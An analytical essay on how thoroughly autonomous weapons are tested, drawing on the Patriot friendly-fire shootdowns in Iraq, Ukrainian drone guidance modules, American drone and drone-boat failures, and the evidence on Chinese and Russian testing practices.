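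It matters a great deal who writes the argument, because a developer who wants approval will tend to look for supporting evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and loosened their meaning, so that a document can look like assurance without providing it. They also insist that assurance has to start from an agreed limit on risk. Directive 3000.09 does not set one, and the figure of one in 1,000 is only an example.

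One possible limit for an autonomous weapon's error rate is the error rate of soldiers doing the same job, much as Kalra and Paddock measured self-driving cars against human drivers. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for military AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That seems too strong, since a commander choosing between a drone and a soldier needs to know which makes fewer errors. But the difference matters when an enemy is looking for weaknesses, because a trick that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software, while soldiers may not all fall for the same trick. An army might therefore reasonably demand a lower error rate from the drone than from the soldier it replaces.

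## How tested and little-tested weapons have fared in combat

No army has published a comparison of tested and untested autonomous weapons in combat. The evidence on whether skipping validation wins battles comes from separate cases, and in most of them a person still chose or approved the target. In the oldest case, an American air defense system stopped the missiles its crews had prepared for but also shot down two friendly jets. In Ukraine, cheap guidance modules reached the front quickly and seem to have succeeded, while several American drones did badly there. American drone boats collided in a trial off California, and a year later boats of the same kind hit an Iranian naval base.

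### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot is a system of radars, computers and interceptor missiles that the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify each object on the radar, down to the type of missile, and show it to the crew as an icon on a screen. In an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also sends a coded signal to approaching aircraft, and a friendly plane's transponder should reply automatically. If the transponder doesn't reply and the computers misclassify the plane as a missile, the crew sees a missile icon on the screen.

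During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. About 60 American and allied batteries took part, and they fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. It called the Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success", though it noted that the Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

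The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and destroyed it, killing both crew members, according to the British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). The error was especially dangerous because anti-radiation missiles were the only type of target the battery could attack to protect itself.

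US Central Command blamed the mistake on the Tornado's faulty transponder and said the American crew had "fired in perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to Aviation Week. The British defense minister's report also cited the IFF failure, but added that the American soldiers were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions, and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognize the jet.

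In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the plane as a ballistic missile. The crew fired after receiving approval, according to the AI Incident Database entry that reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a separate incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

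The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls:

- The IFF equipment "performed very poorly".
- The batteries often did not know what other radars could see. A battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that link was weak.
- The operating rules, displays and software did not suit the war. Patriots worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. The board thought this would be necessary under a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly planes.

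An Army briefing from the same year supports the third finding. For twelve years the Army had trained the officers who control Patriot fire mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

A very low error rate was enough to cause these deaths. Patriots mistakenly shot down two jets in 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days, or about one in every 20,000 flights. At that rate, if the Army had tested its Patriots with 3,000 friendly flights, it would have had an 86 percent chance of seeing no mistake. But coalition aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every enemy missile, so even this low rate meant that two of the eleven targets in the board's account of Patriot firings were friendly jets.

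The Patriot, though long tested, therefore failed because the war differed from the one its makers and trainers had prepared for. Better tests would not have solved the IFF problem unless somebody was also required to act on the results. Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would help in a crowded sky but could slow the response to a large missile attack. It expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time.

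### Guidance modules in Ukraine

Ukraine, whose soldiers fly small explosive drones by camera, provides the best evidence that fielding a weapon quickly can be worthwhile. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Frontline operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Even highly skilled pilots typically reach only 30 to 50 percent.

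Drone pilots face several problems close to the target. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, making a moving truck hard to follow. Hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot may lose control just before impact.

A guidance module, a small computer usually paired with a camera, takes over for this last stretch. With a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds the target on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target in the image while another flies the drone. If the drone locks on from a kilometer away, it no longer needs the radio link when it reaches the jammed area. At 100 kilometers an hour, it would cross the last 300 meters in about 11 seconds.

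Because the pilot picks the target, a drone with such a module is semi-autonomous. Bondar reports that the modules raise the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. She says she relies on these figures because several people from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed they were correct. Their agreement is better evidence than a single company's advertisement but weaker than a count of launches and hits, and some of the companies she interviewed sell the modules.

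There are several reasons to think the true gain is smaller:

- **The comparison may be unfair.** Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. If commanders gave the scarce modules to their best pilots, the right comparison is with the 30 to 50 percent that skilled pilots achieve. The modules would then improve the hit rate by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.7, instead of Bondar's three to four.
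- **The count may start late.** Some drones crash or get shot down before the pilot finds a target. If only half of them reach the point of locking on, a 75 percent success rate after that point means that about 38 percent of all launches succeed.
- **A hit may not destroy the target.** Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius". It will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where the armor is thin.

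Bondar also finds that one or two drones with guidance can often achieve what would take eight or nine without it. This finding may be derived from the hit rates, which imply roughly the same numbers.

In the Ukrainian guidance trial of September 2026, each of the six products that passed hit in at least two of its three attempts. This gives some independent support for Bondar's figures, but the trial took place on a range, and three attempts per product are too few to measure a hit rate.

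Ukraine did not need to know the exact rate to decide whether to buy the modules. Those from The Fourth Law cost about $50 to $100. Suppose a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, and a module adds $100 to its price.

| Drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without module | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| With module | 18% | 5.6 | $3,300 |
| With module | 35% | 2.9 | $1,700 |
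| With module | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |

The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 to just over 18 percent. Even if the interviewees greatly exaggerated the improvement, Ukraine was probably right to field the modules before anyone had properly measured their effect. A long test campaign would have measured the effect more precisely but would not have changed the decision. However, the table covers only money and hits, not harm to bystanders.

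The Ukrainian military seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Bondar estimated that it wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). She cautioned that the total for 2024 might have been much higher than 10,000. Adoption took longer than the 2025 plan suggests. After the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, still found that neither side was using AI drones at scale, as quoted in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A year later CSIS described target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, but found that no country had yet fielded a drone that could do everything from planning its route to choosing its target.

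### American drones under Russian jamming

Some American drones did badly in Ukraine, including at least one that the Pentagon's requirements had shaped. Skydio built its X2 reconnaissance drone around military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. The X2 therefore used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian jammers could easily block. According to CSIS, the drone lost contact with its operators and damaged Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian troops. This was a failure of validation rather than verification, because the requirements themselves did not suit the war in Ukraine.

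Skydio's staff then made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new model, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without satellite signals. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mostly for reconnaissance. This success supports the argument for learning at the front, though testing on a range with realistic jammers might have exposed the X2's weakness before soldiers depended on it.

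Anduril had similar trouble with its Ghost reconnaissance drone. The company sent about 40 of them early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the drone struggled against Russian electronic warfare, according to four people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Anduril had misjudged both the terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the start. In December 2023 it delivered an updated version, the Ghost X, which it said had fixed the problems.

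The combat record of Anduril's Altius, a drone that can carry explosives, is harder to interpret. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using it in 2024 after drones lost their connections and missed targets when jammed, according to TurDef's *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation*, which cites The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). But Anduril says the hundreds of systems it sent to Ukraine have been effective against many valuable targets, and Britain's defense ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later batch. Both accounts could be true, because jamming over the Black Sea may differ from jamming over the trenches, and the later drones may have been better. Neither side has published how many were launched.

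Shield AI, another American company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone more carefully before using it in Ukraine. In 2024 the company first flew it on a Ukrainian range with seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces, supported by company engineers, then sent it 95 kilometers into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defense battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. Ukraine later ordered more than 200 of the company's drones. The short trial against realistic jamming was a useful guide to how the drone would perform in combat, at least for one mission.

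The V-BAT also shows why a weapon needs trials of more than one property, since it may well resist jamming better than most drones and still crash too often. Two people cited in Jeans's June 2026 Reuters investigation, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, said that more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in Shield AI's own fleet crashed and were lost in testing or training over 18 months. Shield AI did not comment on those crashes, but said that its customers had reported only ten mishaps with the upgraded drone since early 2025, and pointed to 18,000 flight hours since 2019. These figures cover different fleets and periods, so they do not give a crash rate.

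The Pentagon later ran its own jamming trials for small, long-range attack drones in a project called Artemis. It chose four companies within seven months, which is fast for the department. DroneXL's *US Drones Stumble in Alaska* (2025) reports that the tests revealed how far American drones lagged, and that the armed services were reluctant to buy any of them. The trials at least showed the weakness before the services spent much money.

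### Drone boats and other American trials

The US Navy wants boats that can operate in swarms without a person steering each one. Ukraine's successful drone boats are simpler. They are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each, while an American boat can cost a few million dollars, according to Reuters.

In July 2025 the Navy tested boats from rival makers Saronic and BlackSea off the coast of California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, during a separate test, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, whose captain had to be rescued from the water. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication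 between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

Both accidents support Davidovic and Regan's advice to test programs together if they feed data to each other.

The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea would not comment on the accidents, and the Pentagon described its trials as a "competitive and iterative approach".

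In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice command software automatically went idle because they did not follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Sailors warned of safety violations and a possible loss of life. That summer a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, during a ground test. In August a test of Anvil, its anti-drone weapon, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*.

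In November 2025, during an Air Force demonstration over a Florida air base, a plane released an Altius drone that dived 8,000 feet into the ground. The same day, the Pentagon announced that it was buying more Altius drones for up to $50 million. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test shortly after the first crash.

Anduril denied that the failures revealed any underlying flaw in its technology. It called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, attributed the bad publicity partly to a fight with established contractors, telling Semafor that "people get grumpy" when a company disrupts their industry. Hart defends the company more broadly in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, arguing that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield.

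Hart is right that a crash in a trial can be a sign of good testing, since a company that never breaks anything may be avoiding difficult conditions. But Hart's argument holds only if the failures are confined to the test range and the buyer learns about them. Shield AI's trials have injured people, including a Romanian Navy official who lost two fingers to a V-BAT propeller in May 2026. The company blamed a breach of its safety procedures. In another test, a V-BAT failed to detect a small plane carrying a Shield AI employee and his child, and the plane had to turn away.

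Jacob Miller, a former Shield AI product manager, alleges that the company falsified or removed data in its crash reports and used the altered reports to win contracts, including one with Ukraine. He says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Shield AI denies the claims, and no court has ruled on them. If the claims are true, customers bought the company's drone on the basis of false or incomplete crash data, and more tests reported the same way would not have helped them.

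The Pentagon said it had a mandate to "embrace risk, break things, and deliver capabilities at speed and scale" when asked whether it worried that a larger Shield AI drone would use the V-BAT's flight controls.

The fast approach to drone boats eventually seemed to work. American forces began to field Saronic's Corsair in March 2026, according to Task & Purpose (2026), and in June one rescued the crew of an Army helicopter that had come down near Oman. Small Wars Journal's *American Sea Drones See Combat Debut* (2026) reports that three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship repair facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base on July 12, a year after the collision. Days later the Navy confirmed that a BlackSea boat had struck a retired warship, the former USS Peleliu, in an exercise. TWZ's *Navy’s GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026) describes it as the boat's first live-fire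 strike.

The attack on Bandar Abbas was an easy test of autonomy. A repair facility does not move, so planners could choose it in advance, and the boats did not have to tell it apart from anything else. Iran apparently lacked the harbor defenses that Russia began building in Crimea after Ukraine's first boat attacks in 2022, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack*. Central Command said that three boats hit the port but not how many set out. Even if only three set out, the result would be weak evidence of reliability, because three boats that each fail half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of all succeeding.

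The Navy is still learning the drone boats' limits. Its top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said in December 2026 that rough seas have "a lot of detrimental effects" on them and that carrying them across an ocean and keeping them working for months is a major challenge (Altman (2026), in *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*). A Corsair's success in the Gulf is therefore limited evidence of how it would perform in the Pacific.

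### What the record leaves out

All of these cases come from a biased record. Companies and armies advertise hits, while failures usually become public through leaks, lawsuits or soldiers' videos. The Ukrainian Armed Forces would not discuss Anduril's drones with Reuters because Ukrainian law treats weapons' effectiveness as a state secret. Reuters also could not find out how many Altius test flights had failed. Two crashes in several hundred flights would be a respectable result for an experimental drone, but the two known crashes show very little because there may have been other failures.

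The bias also distorts comparisons between countries. In 2024, 96 percent of the million drones that Ukraine sent to the front were Ukrainian-made, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister. Most of their missions probably failed, if the frontline operators' estimates are right, but a cheap drone that misses a trench gets less coverage than a failed American drone from a company worth $30 billion. Press coverage alone therefore does not show that American drones fail more often than Ukrainian ones.

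Deaths from mistaken attacks are the largest gap in the evidence. The Patriot shootdowns are well documented because they killed British and American aircrew, and both governments investigated. Even so, the Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report remains classified. When a drone hits a civilian van behind enemy lines, there may be no investigation. None of the Ukrainian hit rates count attacks on the wrong vehicles or people, so a module could look equally successful whether it had harmed no bystanders or hundreds.

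Evidence about weapons that choose their own targets is scarcer still. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones being used in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this, according to Just Security. The public does not know how many drones the Libyan government's forces launched, what the drones hit, or whether a person had marked the targets beforehand. Apart from such disputed cases and Russia's V2U drone, the combat record mostly covers weapons whose targets a human operator picks or approves.

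### When speed paid

Skipping part of the testing was worthwhile for Ukraine's guidance modules, partly because a failure wastes only a cheap drone. Losing fifty V-BATs, at about $1 million each, costs some $50 million. But the Patriot's mistakes were terrible because they killed aircrew, whatever the interceptors cost.

Who picks the target and what that person can see matter more for preventing unintended engagements. A Ukrainian pilot looks at a truck and marks it before the module takes over. Testers then mainly need to show that the drone stays on that truck, and if it doesn't, it usually misses. The Patriot crews also made a decision, but they were judging an icon that the computers had already labeled as a missile. A person who can only confirm the machine's conclusion adds little protection, especially if the army has trained her to trust it.

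The surroundings then determine how much harm a given error rate does. Suppose that for every real target there are r objects that the weapon should leave alone, that it attacks each of those with probability e, and that it attacks each real target with probability d. The share of its attacks that go wrong is:

re / (re + d)

The table applies this to the Patriots and to the truck-hunting drone. As in the earlier example, the drone's software finds 70 percent of trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for targets. The drone is assumed to attack everything it marks.

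| Case | Objects to spare per target (r) | Chance of attacking each (e) | Share of attacks that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriots in Iraq | 4,600 | 1 in 20,500 | 18% |
| Drone on a busy road | 10 | 5% | 42% |
| Drone on an emptied front | 0.1 | 5% | 0.7% |

The drone runs the same software on the road and at the front, but the share of its attacks made on the wrong target is about 60 times higher on the road. An army could field the drone where almost everyone has fled and see excellent results, then get very poor ones when the fighting reaches a town. The Patriots had a far lower error rate than the drone, but so many friendly flights passed around them that nearly a fifth of their targets were the wrong ones.

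Some autonomous weapons avoid much of this problem because few civilian objects resemble their targets. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. Civilian vehicles such as buses do not carry air defense radars, but friendly air defense batteries do.

Fielding weapons quickly is therefore easiest to justify when they are cheap and have a pilot who can see the target, or when they are used where there is almost nothing else to hit. It is hardest to justify for a drone that chooses among vehicles on a shared road. No public combat record shows that an army gained by fielding such a drone without testing it.

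Ukrainian companies are moving toward such drones in small steps. The Fourth Law already has a guidance module in use and plans to add automatic bombing, then software that finds targets by itself, then navigation without satellites, and finally automatic takeoff and landing. After the first three additions, the company hopes that a pilot will only have to launch the drone and give it a point on the map. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, is also working toward drones that find and attack targets independently. Its current software can recognize civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, which could help a drone spare civilian vehicles, but only if the software tells them apart reliably and its users instruct it not to attack them. Soldiers who have seen The Fourth Law's guidance module hit truck after truck may trust the later versions too, even though a pilot chose those trucks and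 the hits are no evidence of how often the new software would target a civilian vehicle such as a bus.

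## How carefully China and Russia test their autonomous weapons

The argument for hurrying depends on the belief that adversaries skip the work, which President Trump's June 2026 memorandum implied without evidence. People who hold this belief often run together three claims:

- **Rivals test less.** Their weapons go through fewer trials, or easier ones.
- **Rivals accept more risk.** They field weapons with error rates that another army would reject.
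- **Outsiders cannot see how rivals test.**

Suppose two armies each fly the truck-hunting drone 3,000 times and find that it attacks a civilian vehicle on one flight in 50. If one army returns the drone to its engineers and the other sends it into combat, they have tested it equally but differ in how much harm they will accept. Chinese and Russian secrecy is not evidence of carelessness or risk-taking, since the Pentagon does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons either.

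### What Chinese military writers say

The most detailed public evidence on China comes from *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, wrote 20 of those, and engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote 16.

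Chinese writers on autonomous weapons have worries that would be familiar to American testers. They write that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacks standards for testing "intelligent" weapons. Some propose standard data sets for evaluating AI-guided missiles, or special test sites for uncrewed equipment. Others want suppliers to test each sensor and radio link separately before anyone tests the whole system. They expect untrustworthy AI to kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start wars by mistake, and they think soldiers may refuse to use it.

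Data is a problem more specific to China. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has few combat records to train on, and some of the authors consider its exercises too small and too mild to make up for the shortage. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the military still keeps some data on paper. A Chinese team building the truck-hunting drone could test it carefully and still validate it badly, because the team might have thousands of pictures of clean trucks on exercise and few of trucks under netting.

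The articles show that people in China's defense establishment know what good testing requires, but they don't show whether weapons programs test that way. Many of the writers probably have no access to secret programs, and Bresnick doesn't claim that they influence the PLA. He also chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they can't show how common such concerns are.

Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he counted recommendations for improvement as signs of present weakness. This is a sensible way to read a censored literature, but it makes comparison with the United States difficult. American auditors and test officials also publish long lists of recommendations, so the same method would make American testing look poor too.

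The articles also predate most of what armies have learned about drones in Ukraine. A newer study, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are better evidence of what the PLA wants to buy than of how it tests, although a request for a test range or evaluation software would provide some evidence about testing.

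### Control from the center

China's defense leaders have publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The same article describes a patent filing by Beihang University, which does military aviation research. Its researchers are using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, to improve how drone swarms make decisions when targeting small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

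The promise and the patent may be compatible, because "human control" can mean very little. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons partly as ones that people cannot stop once started and that kill regardless of the target. The truck-hunting drone would probably fall outside that definition because it is meant to attack only trucks.

China's leaders have a stronger reason to keep control of their weapons than their promise to do so. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, and a drone that attacked the wrong ship near Taiwan could start a war at a time the party did not choose. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick suggests that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit its use of software that advises commanders.

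But centralization can also favor autonomy. Leaders who distrust their officers may prefer a machine that follows its program to a captain who uses his own judgment. And once wartime jamming has cut the communication links, they would have to choose between weapons that select their own targets and weapons that do nothing. The wish for control is therefore a good reason to expect caution in peacetime, but a weaker one during a war.

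### The V2U

Wreckage of Russian weapons is available to examine. Russia began using the V2U, a small attack drone, in February 2025, according to Just Security. That June, when Russian forces were flying it on the Sumy front in northeastern Ukraine, Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

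The V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* lists mostly Chinese parts, along with a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer. In the fullest account, CSIS's April 2026 report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar writes that the V2U carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and reportedly runs YOLOv5, a common program for detecting objects in images.

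Its makers have clearly been changing it in the field. The drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, but those from October and November had no external communications. Russian engineers have also built a gasoline-powered version with a longer range and a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute.

This evidence suggests but doesn't prove that the V2U chooses its own targets. Without a modem, nobody can steer it or approve its attack, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either. The camera and computer might serve only for navigation. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s. The detection software is the strongest evidence, because a drone has little use for it unless it is looking for something. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded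 a fully autonomous system, which seems about right. Calibre Defence, in *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, adds that the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its makers trained the models well, but expects "a lot of nuance" in the claim.

In the most alarming and least certain incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar interprets this as the drones acting autonomously. However, the V2Us that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems, and according to UNITED24 Media, operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card, so a person may have redirected the group. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognize one another by markings on their wings, but she says this is an inference.

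Much of the coverage of the V2U repeats claims from the same Ukrainian agency, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025*, for example, attributes its claims to the agency. The institute's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator's guidance. Bondar's report draws on more sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, but its technical evidence on the V2U still comes mainly from Ukrainians who examined the wreckage.

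The agency has found the Nvidia computer in other Russian weapons, including a new cruise missile and, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025), a Shahed attack drone. The computer is general-purpose and costs a few hundred dollars, so finding one in a weapon shows what the weapon might be able to do, but not what its software does.

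### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes The New York Times's investigation. Ukrainian officials and experts believe that operators sent the drone toward that gas station, where its software was supposed to pick out propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building, and Kramer, who reported the story for the Times, writes that it crashed into a wall.

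The evidence is better than for the V2U's early attacks. Meduza (2026) reports that about six drones flew together and none transmitted a radio signal. The Ukrainians also said that the onboard computer was unencrypted and held terrain images and code listing the kinds of target the software was trained to recognize. Times reporters saw two other drones from the attacks on the city and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia identified as its own. But their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

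News reports called the drone fully autonomous, but it might count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, since a person chose the gas station and the tanks there are arguably a specific target group. For validation, the label matters less than the drone's failure to avoid a building beside its target. A trial among mock buildings could have exposed such a fault. The crash doesn't show whether Russia ran such a trial, because well-tested drones crash too.

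Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, Russia is experimenting over a city where any miss may kill someone, and aiming at a gas station. This is strong evidence that Russia accepts a high risk to Ukrainian civilians, but much weaker evidence about how many errors Russian commanders would accept from a drone that might attack their own troops.

### Combat as Russia's proving ground

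Bondar finds that Russia often lets civilian engineers and volunteers develop weapons in garages and pays for mass production once the weapons have worked in combat. The Molniya drone began this way. The first reports of its use date from May 2024, and by September 2025 Russia was launching about 2,200 of one model in a month. In the mass-produced versions, as with Ukraine's guidance modules, an operator picks the target. The software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but doesn't identify whether the object is a truck or a bus.

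Russia does carry out some testing away from combat:

- Private drone schools let operators try new equipment during training and pass their complaints to the engineers.
- Project Archangel, a volunteer network, agreed in August 2025 to help the arms maker Kalashnikov evaluate designs from independent developers.
- The drone maker Kronshtadt offers a system for retraining image recognizers on a user's own footage, with a step for checking the data.
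- A draft government strategy calls for more test ranges and for certification of AI-enabled autonomous aircraft.

These efforts are mostly about whether a weapon works and how quickly its makers can improve it. None is evidence that anyone measures how often the weapon attacks civilians. But the same is true of Ukraine's published guidance trial, and the public record does not show that Russia tests less than Ukraine does.

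Russia's accident record gives some support to the idea that it tolerates more risk, even to its own people. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. But the cause could be poor maintenance or training rather than poor testing, and submarines are very different from drone software.

### Why outsiders misjudge

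Secrecy leaves analysts with little evidence of how carefully China and Russia test their autonomous weapons, and silence is itself weak evidence of carelessness if even a careful country would rarely publish its results. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China tests a certain weapon carefully. She expects China to publish its results one time in 50 if it does, and never if it doesn't. If China publishes nothing, her estimate should fall only to 49.5 percent.

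Russian manufacturers' advertising can also lead outsiders to believe that machines are making decisions that people still make. From 2021 Kronshtadt promoted a drone called Grom that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. Bondar found no public evidence that any such swarm had reached the field, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. ZALA Aero said that its Lancet drones had hit fast Ukrainian drone boats, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video thought a person had probably steered the final approach.

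Both sides in a war sometimes have reasons to exaggerate the same weapon. In September 2026 the Russian state broadcaster RT reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, had said Russia was ahead in AI drones and that its software could recognize a soldier by his weapon. Russian experts interviewed by RT agreed. Such a warning helps Ukraine ask for money and equipment, and it flatters the Russian arms industry. Beskrestnov may be right, but because both sides benefit from the claim, their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

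People also tend to assume that a rival has fewer scruples. In a November 2026 investigation, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian news site AIN wrote that Russia was moving deliberately toward full autonomy while the "civilized world" kept a human in the loop. Yet Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, as its former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight around mid-2024. Russians accuse Ukraine of the same thing. Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, cites security sources who say that Ukraine's AI drones often fly deep into Russia with no operator in control.

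Molfar and AIN also argue that large numbers of drones would make up for a 25 percent error rate, a figure they use as an illustration, not a measurement of any Russian drone. This holds for an attacker who cares only about hitting the target. If each of four drones has an independent 25 percent chance of going wrong, there is a 99.6 percent chance that at least one works, but on average one still goes wrong. An army that reasons this way may have tested its drones thoroughly and decided that the error rate doesn't matter.

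American fears of a "missile gap" show how these habits combine. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies could see little of the country, and they estimated that the Soviets could build as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s if they tried. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had.

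The comparison is imperfect because the missile gap concerned the number of missiles, and satellites could count launchers, but they cannot show how many buses a drone avoided attacking in its trials.

### What would settle it

Some Chinese experts consider their country's testing of autonomous weapons inadequate, but the evidence does not show that China tests less than the United States or would accept more errors. Good evidence shows that Russia experiments in combat and tolerates danger to Ukrainian civilians, but nobody outside Russia knows how much it tests its weapons before using them there.

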